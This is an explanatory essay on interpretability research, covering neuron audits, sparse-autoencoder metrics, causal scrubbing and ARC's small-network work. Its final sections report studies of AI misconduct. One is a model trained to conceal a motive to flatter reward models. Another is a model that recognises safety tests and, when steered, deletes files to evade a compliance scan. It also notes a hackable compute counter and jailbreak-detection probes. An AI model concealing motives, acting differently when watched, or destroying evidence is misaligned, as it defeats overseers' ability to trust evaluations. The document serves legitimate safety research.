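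Cammarata also rejects the circuit that he and Chris Olah used to introduce the idea of superposition. In 2019, a car feature seemed to them to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Even if superposition doesn't explain why neurons respond to unrelated things, neurons could still be the wrong units to study. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other explanations. The simplest is that features may be separate without lining up with neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "cat" by the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "car" by (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the network has no more features than neurons and can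 tell the two concepts apart perfectly because their directions are at right angles.

SAEs do not settle the question either. Researchers who applied them to InceptionV1 found that they could split some neurons with several meanings into features with fewer meanings. Someone who believes in superposition would expect this result, but so would Cammarata, because an SAE could also split a neuron for V shapes into features for V shapes on cats and V shapes on cars.

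### What the audit counted

Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two may mean different things, so the audit counts these poles separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

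Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole, for a total of about 3.3 million poles. If the estimate holds across the model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles remain unexplained. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look tidier, because a neuron that detects legal language when positive and cooking when negative would count as two poles with one function each.

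The number of poles with one main job depends on what counts as a job and which activations are ignored as too weak. The audit's "Titanic" neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If the weaker activations are included, its subject seems closer to the age of steam than to one ship. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices. He does not think a single score is very important, and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

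Some neurons seem to have a second, unrelated function only because of the tools used to study them. The Titanic neuron seemed to have one until the researchers noticed that it often fired when the next word was going to be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. This supports Cammarata's view that networks often look messy because the instruments are poor. It also shows that researchers can revise their judgement of a neuron after looking harder, and they may look harder at neurons that seem to count against their theory.

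Supporters of the essay have compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons explained in 2023 by an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, but that project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Cammarata thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by about 4 percentage points, far less than the gap between 1.7 and 70.

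Most of the gap must therefore come from better tools or an easier standard. The 2023 test required an explanation to capture more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail, because its weaker activity varies for reasons that a short explanation leaves out. Better tools and an easier standard probably both contributed to the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent, but the figures do not show how much is due to each.

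Goodfire's companion paper relies less on judgements about what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and set out three results that would have counted against their case. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to a wide range of inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

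The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

An average can hide a few large failures, though. If the loss was originally 2, the rise is 0.058 per word. The model might have become slightly worse at predicting every word, or it might have predicted 99 words in 100 as well as before and given the remaining one a probability about 330 times lower. The second case would be much more worrying for safety, since the weak activations might matter most in unusual situations.

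AI agents then ran experiments on single neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description can pass it while being too broad. "Mentions Colorado" would do well even for a neuron that responded only to Colorado's mountains. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or pieces of words. This is stronger evidence, because someone who had misunderstood a neuron would be unlikely to write such text.

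The paper is more cautious than the essay. It grants that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and describes a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second use involving tornadoes. Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have published a replication of either study. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs AI companies keep private. The writer thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some of the techniques will.

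### Enthusiasm outside the field, caution within it

Many of the most excited readers did not work on interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, said that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in his longer essay, where he wrote that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

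Interpretability researchers were much calmer. Evžen Wybitul joked on social media that people at OpenAI who worked outside the field were greeting the essay as the second coming of Christ, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were saying it was fine. Neel Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting, but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its example neurons still looked to him as if they had more than one meaning.

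Gao's lukewarm reaction is notable because he shares Cammarata's ambition, and he would have had more reason than most to celebrate if the essay had shown that full understanding was close. His recent work is on sparse networks, so his reaction is not explained by reluctance to accept that years of work on SAEs had addressed the wrong problem, as some other researchers' reactions might be.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

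Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main job a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how the model works. A person could name the main job of every neuron and still not understand how the neurons work together.

### From labels to a computation

A neuron's label describes when the neuron fires. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know what caused the neuron to fire and how its firing affected the rest of the network.

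Suppose a coding model has one neuron for "this code has a bug", with activation b, and another for "the user wants reassurance", with activation u. The score for reporting the bug is 2b − u in one version of the model and 2b − 3u in another. When both activations are 1, the first version scores 1 and reports the bug, while the second scores −1 and does not. The neurons' labels are correct and identical in both versions, so the difference that matters for safety is in the weights.

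Real computations involve many more neurons, as well as attention heads, which the audit does not count. The circuit that Wang's team found in GPT-2 small for choosing between Mary and John consists entirely of attention heads, so someone could label every neuron in the model perfectly without learning how it makes that choice.

Cammarata knows that labels are not enough, and has come to think of neurons "more as control flow", the part of a program that determines what runs next. He now asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Tigges and colleagues likewise group a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and how later ones used them, and treat the topic of the text as secondary. They found that most neurons have a single such use, or one that matters far more than the others. This work goes beyond labelling but still describes the network one neuron at a time.

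Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it progresses. He compares it to a crossword or a jigsaw, in which each part solved narrows the options for the rest. He suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that people care about. "Deception" is hard to find among neurons nobody understands, but someone who understands the surrounding neurons can see which ones contribute to deceptive behaviour and how. He raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative.

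His essay includes an example of neurons working together. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When the researchers remove a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, its answer changes to "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" falls to 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons leaves that probability at 91 per cent.

Yavuz, an engineer who works independently of Goodfire, asked how much such an experiment proves. He selected 12 neurons in a small model that was choosing a country's capital from two options. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the selected neurons had much the same effect on new questions. By the usual standards, he had found neurons that help the model recall capitals.

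But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had taken on questions about other countries, the answers barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could carry little information about Paris or Stockholm. Disabling neurons can change a model's answers even if those neurons don't store the relevant facts.

He then wrote 20 two-step riddles, including one about *The Lion King*, and tested three small models on the ones they could solve. For each riddle, he took the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the first step alone ("Simba" is the answer in the *Lion King* case) and copied them into the full riddle. The model then ranked the first-step answer above the right one in 28 of 32 cases, and never did so when he used random neurons. But copying activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part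 of the effect came simply from disrupting the model's processing.

Yavuz could test every combination of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. Nobody could do the same with the 26 heads in Wang's circuit. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest combination that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, he found two combinations with no neurons in common, each of which could change the answer by itself.

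The comparison with a crossword, which has only one solution, has a problem when two separate sets of neurons can each change an answer, because identifying one set does not show what the network relied on. Yavuz cites other researchers who found circuits with different structures that each accounted for the same behaviour of a large language model. A full explanation would have to include all the alternatives and the conditions under which each one matters.

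Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute the original result. His findings may also be less discouraging for large models than they first appear. He found separate combinations in 13 of the 15 cases where the small models weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where they strongly preferred it. If larger models are more confident, their answers may depend on fewer alternatives. He chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new riddles.

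## How researchers measure progress

Researchers have no agreed measure of progress, which helps explain how Cammarata could arrive at 90 per cent and Hilton at 0.01. Some score the explanation itself, and others check whether it helps with a practical task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks whether an explanation lets people calculate how well a network performs without running it. A method can do well by one standard and badly by another, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did.

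### Scoring an explanation

The basic score for an SAE is its reconstruction error, or how far its rewritten activations are from the originals. In the imaginary three-neuron model, the kitten sentence produces the activations (1.2, 0.7, 0.35). An SAE that finds "cat" and "chair" but gives each only 90 per cent of its true strength returns (1.08, 0.63, 0.315). The error is the sum of the squared differences, about 0.02, divided by the sum of the squared original activations, about 2.05, which comes to 1 per cent.

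An SAE that got "cat" and "chair" slightly wrong would have about the same error as one that got both exactly right but missed a weak third feature. If the missed feature were "nobody will check this", the second SAE would be much worse for safety work despite the similar score.

Sparsity is the average number of features the SAE uses per input. For the kitten sentence, it uses two. Using more features usually lowers the error but gives people more to read, so researchers judge SAEs on both numbers together. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues claimed a "Pareto improvement" for the new design they presented in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), meaning that it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

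Researchers also want to know whether the model still works when it has to use the rewritten activations. They run the model three times, once normally, once with the SAE's version of a layer's activations, and once with that layer's activations set to zero. They then compare the losses:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

A score of 100 per cent means that the model predicts text as well with the sparse autoencoder's version of a layer's activations as with the originals, and zero means that it predicts no better than with the layer switched off.

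An SAE can score highly even when it removes one of the model's capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal loss is 2 and the loss with the layer switched off is 12. Suppose also that the SAE preserves everything the model needs for ordinary text but nothing it needs for computer code, which makes up 2 per cent of the words. The model can no longer program, but its loss rises to 12 only on code and stays at 2 on ordinary text, for an average of 2.2. The loss recovered is (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2), or 98 per cent.

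The score also depends on what researchers compare the SAE with. If they replaced the layer's activations with their averages instead of zeros, the loss might rise only to 4. The same SAE would then score 90 per cent.

To measure whether anyone can understand the features, researchers have a language model write a description of each feature from examples of text that activates it. They then ask a model to predict from the description how strongly the feature will activate on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

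Averaging these scores can be misleading too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an imaginary SAE that would score very well, with 100,000 features for a layer of 1,000 neurons. A thousand of the features copy the neurons, so the reconstruction is perfect, and the other 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words. People could easily understand 99 per cent of the features, but the reconstruction would depend entirely on the remaining 1 per cent.

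Sparsity would expose this extreme case, because about a thousand features would be active at once. But real SAEs have a milder version of the problem. Smith and colleagues found that two popular designs produced some features that were active on a large share of words and that people often could not make sense of. The usual sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because it limits only the average number of active features. Two features that are each active on a quarter of words incur the same penalty as one that is active on half of them and one that is never active. The researchers removed most of these features by penalising frequent ones more heavily. They also recommend giving more weight to frequently active features when averaging across features.

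### Replacing what should not matter

A description of a feature gives little information about how the network uses it. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present a method for testing a whole account of a behaviour, including what information each part of the model carries and how the parts combine it. The method relies on the idea that any such account implies that some activations could be changed without affecting the behaviour.

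For example, suppose a researcher thinks that the model predicts "purr" after the kitten sentence because one attention head's output indicates that the sentence is about a cat. If so, it should not matter which cat sentence the head's activations come from. The researcher replaces them with the head's activations from another sentence about a cat, such as "The tabby chased the mouse and". For components that supposedly play no part, the researcher uses activations from sentences chosen at random. The researcher repeats this with many sentences and checks whether the model's predictions are as good as before.

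If "purr" becomes less likely, the explanation of the head is incomplete. Perhaps the head's output also carries the information that the cat is settling down, which was not true of the tabby. Wang and colleagues could not have found this kind of mistake with the test they used on their circuit of 26 heads. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and left the heads inside unchanged. This showed how much the 26 heads could do together, but not whether the researchers were right about what each one did.

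Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports using the method to refine explanations of how a small language model copies earlier patterns (induction) and how another small network checks whether brackets are balanced.

A poor explanation can still pass the test. If researchers claim that every detail of every activation matters, they have nothing to replace, so the behaviour holds perfectly even though they have explained nothing. Errors can also cancel out. If the replacements raise the loss from 2 to 3 on half the sentences and lower it from 2 to 1 on the other half, the average doesn't change. *interpretability science*, an essay on a researcher's personal site, raises this problem and questions how much any single percentage can show.

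In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao proposes two stricter tests of this kind. For features, researchers would replace the model's real activations with ones predicted from written descriptions of the features, and see whether the model still performs as well. For circuits, they would use causal scrubbing or something better. His team's tests of its sparse circuits were stricter than Wang's because the team replaced everything outside a circuit with averages taken from all kinds of text rather than only from similar sentences, but he says they were still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

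Gao writes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics his field can devise. He doesn't specify the metrics, but a strict test could have this result. For example, if replacing one layer with its explanation preserved 95 per cent of a model's performance, and the losses compounded across layers, replacing 100 layers would preserve about 0.6 per cent.

Gao sees the zeros as good news because they leave the field plenty of progress to measure. He points out that AI developers also lack a good definition of AGI, yet have made very rapid progress by improving their scores on imperfect tests. But researchers cannot use a test on which every method scores zero to compare methods, so they have to use weaker tests for now. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no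 more impressive than the last one. He thinks the field has to solve this by giving more credit for rigour.

The zeros also give context for Cammarata's figures, since nobody has shown that a large model would still work if its neurons behaved only as described.

### The hopes for sparse autoencoders

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could separate some of the overlapping features in language models. If the method worked well enough, people could read any activation as a short list of concepts, and many other problems in interpretability would become much easier. By April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make SAEs work on larger models and to study their basic science.

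Nanda's team later judged that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the hope was realistic. The team had shown that the method still worked on very large models and had reduced the reconstruction error. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a given reduction would let people do.

Smith and colleagues could not check the features found by their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against the right answers, because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. The SAEs clearly found far more structure than chance would produce. But when the team typed in an arbitrary sentence, the features that became active did not seem to match clear explanations, and the team came to doubt that a single true set of concepts exists.

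The researchers decided to look for a practical task on which to test sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that a method that would eventually help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model should already make something new possible.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team tried to detect users' harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Some were ordinary linear probes, which could use every number in a layer. Others could use only one SAE feature or a handful of them.

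The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to do worse on familiar prompts and better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as the wording of a particular jailbreak. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features, such as "violence" or "danger", should be less prone to this.

To test this, they trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak and held back two other kinds. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a training prompt that quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different collections, and the harmless ones included requests to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

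The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The single-feature classifiers were much worse and could not fit the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted them well and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. In case the SAEs had lacked suitable training data, the team also retrained them on conversations with the chatbot, but this closed only about half the gap.

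Another experiment helps explain the result. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Someone who looked only at the reconstruction error, or tested only familiar prompts, would probably have missed this.

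The test is less decisive than the scores suggest, because the linear probe was almost perfect and the SAE classifiers could at best have matched it. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would have struggled. In hindsight, the team is much less sure that a good SAE should have outperformed the probe.

The task also suited probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. One of the main attractions of SAEs is that they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The researchers did not set out to test that, but they found some evidence of it by accident.

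### What other tests found

The DeepMind team said this result alone would not have led it to change direction. But other groups had tried SAEs on other tasks, and most of their results were also disappointing.

| Task | How SAEs compared with simpler methods |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Worse than linear probes, especially on unfamiliar prompts |
| Detecting misuse of biology | Slightly better in a test by Anthropic |
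| Detecting deception | Worse than linear probes in a test by Apollo Research |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Poor results |
| Steering | Poor results |
| Preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern | Better when labelled examples were scarce |

In the most thorough comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers against ordinary ones on many datasets. They chose difficult conditions, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, because they thought SAEs should have an advantage there. On average, the SAE classifiers did worse in every condition. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, so the researchers also tried adding them to a set of other methods, but this did not consistently improve on the other methods alone.

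Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the DeepMind one, so the two studies are not fully independent. The studies' agreement is still informative because the researchers wanted the opposite result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly "tricked" the team, then disappeared when it tried harder to find a good alternative.

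Some of the earlier successes reported for SAEs are open to doubt. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the studies reporting a benefit had each examined a single example in detail, and that their comparison methods varied in quality. Anthropic's SAE classifier may have done well on biology because it used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, while a simple probe may look at only one position. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe with its own attention mechanism, which can also draw on the whole prompt, could remove that kind of advantage.

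In March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It still saw some use for SAEs, but it no longer expected them to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too much in them. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should have had less trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. It planned to study other topics, including models that write out long chains of reasoning and models deliberately trained to deceive.

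The team still wanted some people to improve SAEs, but by studying their known faults instead of further lowering reconstruction error. In one such fault, feature absorption, a general "cat" feature might fail to activate on kittens because a separate "kitten" feature activates instead, so anyone relying on the "cat" feature would miss them. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, seemed to reduce this problem substantially.

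SAEs remained useful for exploration. In an early version of the harmful-request experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because all the harmful examples were instructions while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers corrected the data, and they aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

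Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result with sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the labels were wrong that a single SAE feature was about as accurate as the labels. But they showed that such problems can also be found without an SAE, by reading the passages to which a linear probe responds most strongly. In both cases, the SAE revealed more about the data than about the model.

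Nanda's team has since credited SAEs with some discoveries about models, such as signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. The team recommends using an SAE when researchers don't know what to look for. Once they have a concept in mind, they usually do better by collecting examples of it and training a probe.

### Explaining a network with 432 parameters

A researcher with Gao's goals needs a measure of success other than probe accuracy, because a linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly does not explain how the model recognises them. ARC proposed one in January 2026, partly in response to the argument between the ambitious and pragmatic camps. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has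 32 parameters, and it made a serious attempt to understand one with 432 but failed.

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 3, 9, 7 and 1, the answer is the third position. ARC regards an explanation of such a network as a way to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate is good enough for practical purposes if it is at least as accurate as one from random tests that use the same amount of computing power.

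The smallest network ARC describes has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. A geometric calculation predicts about one mistake in every 2π × 2,048 cases, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating such a low rate by testing examples would take tens of thousands of them.

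ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. It assigns a number of bits to every fact in the explanation that could have been otherwise. The sign of a weight counts as one bit, like the result of a coin toss. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities, a total of 40. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which roughly measures how unlikely it would be to find such a good network by chance. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

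Researchers cannot pass this test by claiming that everything matters, as they could with causal scrubbing, because every detail counts against the explanation. Checking every case also fails for larger networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon need far more information than the weights contain.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as random testing.

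The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Several track the largest number so far while ignoring one position, which gives the second-largest number if the ignored position held the largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version, and most of the remaining 11 have too many connections to separate in the same way. It also had no way to handle the small errors in its descriptions, which matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

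On a count of neurons like Cammarata's, ARC would score 5 out of 16, or 31 per cent. ARC rates its own progress lower, because it cannot yet use what it knows to produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

ARC argues that anyone who wants to fully understand a large language model will practically have to be able to explain these networks first, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This is a strong argument against expecting full understanding soon. However, a language model might do the task in a way that is easier to explain, because it has room for separate mechanisms, while a network with 16 neurons may have to use each of them for several purposes. The 432-parameter network may therefore be unusually hard to explain for its size.

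ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability", because it wants to find explanations automatically and doesn't need people to read them.

ARC's researchers have made progress on an easier problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output by calculating how each layer changes the statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how much they vary together. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as random testing. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than it.

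The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computing power as 5,695 random tests, it could estimate the probability of an event that occurs about once in 570,000 cases, with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. That many random tests would almost always find no cases. Developers face the same difficulty when they want to know whether a model might very occasionally lie, so a method that worked on trained models would be extremely useful. But ARC describes the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Wu and colleagues think a solution will probably need information about how training selected the weights.

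### Good scores for the wrong reasons

In 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve these algorithms, with help from the competition website AIcrowd. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and estimate their average outputs with limited computing power. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the reference for random testing. The entry uses the same set of well-chosen inputs for every network. This is legitimate and clever, but it improves how people test a network without requiring them to learn anything about how a particular network works.

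The rules allow any method, because ARC ultimately wants whichever works best. ARC warned contestants that its program for counting the computing power they used was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts in the computer's memory, and told them not to hack it.

The harmful-request experiment could have gone wrong in a similar way without anyone cheating. Before the team corrected its data, a classifier could have gained accuracy by detecting question marks. It would have scored better on the task but failed when someone phrased a harmful request as a question. The team found the problem by examining what the classifier used, and a comparison of scores leaves out this benefit of understanding.

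Even an honest score on a well-designed task may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Smith and colleagues found it harder than expected to decide how much to conclude from any one result. A method can succeed because the example suited it unusually well, or for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. A good method can also fail because researchers applied it to the wrong problem. Results from several unrelated tasks are more convincing, which is why the run of disappointing results counted for more than the DeepMind experiment by itself.

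Scores for explanations have the opposite weakness, because researchers can improve them for years without finding out whether the explanations are useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error, which newer SAEs had steadily reduced, may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in his preferred metrics too and replace them, which he considers normal in a healthy field. But the DeepMind team would not have learned from a stricter internal score that a linear probe was better at catching harmful requests.

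Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will give $10,000 in the first phase of the contest and $20,000 in the second to the method that most improves its understanding of the problem, regardless of the method's score. ARC is less interested in entries that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. Its researchers will choose the winners at their own discretion because they have no formula for measuring how much they have learned from a method.

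## What partial tools have found in today's models

In an auditing game, some researchers train a flaw into a model and others try to find it. This makes it easy to judge a tool, because the first group knows the right answer. Developers examining a model before release have no known answer to check a tool's findings against.

### A model that flatters its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a hidden motive to please reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. The model first read documents about an invented paper, attributed to researchers at the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes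 with chocolate, to potentially harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Teams that did not know the motive then investigated the model, some with black-box access and some with access to its internals. To succeed, a team had to discover the one motive behind dozens of odd habits, not just spot a single habit such as putting chocolate in a recipe.

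Interpretability tools could help investigators win the game, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools did so by leading investigators back to the training data. This became clearer when AI agents played. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. An ordinary search could also work. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let an agent search only the text from the first stage of training, it often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

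A pragmatic researcher can still count this as a success, since developers have their own training data and need good ways to search it. Someone with Gao's goals would learn little from it, because the winners did not have to explain how the model's belief about its graders leads it to put chocolate in a recipe. A critic would doubt that the game resembles the real problem. A motive that arises by accident may come from a few scattered examples, or from none that anyone could identify, so a search of the training data would not turn up a document like the Oxford paper.

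### A perfect record on 100 tests

Companies publish a system card with a new model to report its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release.

The audit used 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model is an assistant at a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan may soon expose this, but a maintenance window gives the model a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios. However, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios that it seemed to be in a test.

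The simplest response would be to exclude those cases and count the rest. That would leave fewer than 20 scenarios, too few to rule out a 13 per cent rate of misbehaviour with 95 per cent confidence, even if the model behaved well in all of them. It would also fail to exclude any case in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the activity of its features in an early version of the model and in the final one. The feature whose activity on the test scenarios had grown most responded to fake or suspicious content. They also made directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". This gave them 14 directions in all, and they steered the model away from each in turn.

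Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, though the rate was 5 per cent of scenarios or less for most directions and 8 or 9 per cent at worst. Steering away from ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour did not come simply from disturbing the model. In the scenario about the students, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Without steering, it had refused and had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it may have recognised one without saying so.

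The 8 per cent is the largest of 14 results, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, so it is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. With only 100 scenarios, it is also statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11 per cent. This test alone therefore cannot show that Sonnet 4.5 would still have done better than Sonnet 4 if it had not recognised the scenarios as tests. Other tests are more reassuring. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved a few per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. On scenarios about financial crime, steering caused no misbehaviour.

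The researchers also tried a method that needs only the outputs of two models. For each possible next word, it exaggerates the change from the old model to the new one:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a word's score has risen from 1 to 3, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 5. The amplified model remarked on tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. This hinted at silent awareness without anyone having to look inside the model. But amplification could not show how the model would behave without that awareness, while steering gave at least a rough answer.

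Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's improvement. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. But it called its search for signs of deception "far from airtight" and said it did not yet understand the mechanism. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be bad.

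Apollo Research, an outside tester, also could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that evaluation awareness was not the main cause, because the model also improved on tests it could not have distinguished from real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* warns against concluding that the model was secretly misaligned.

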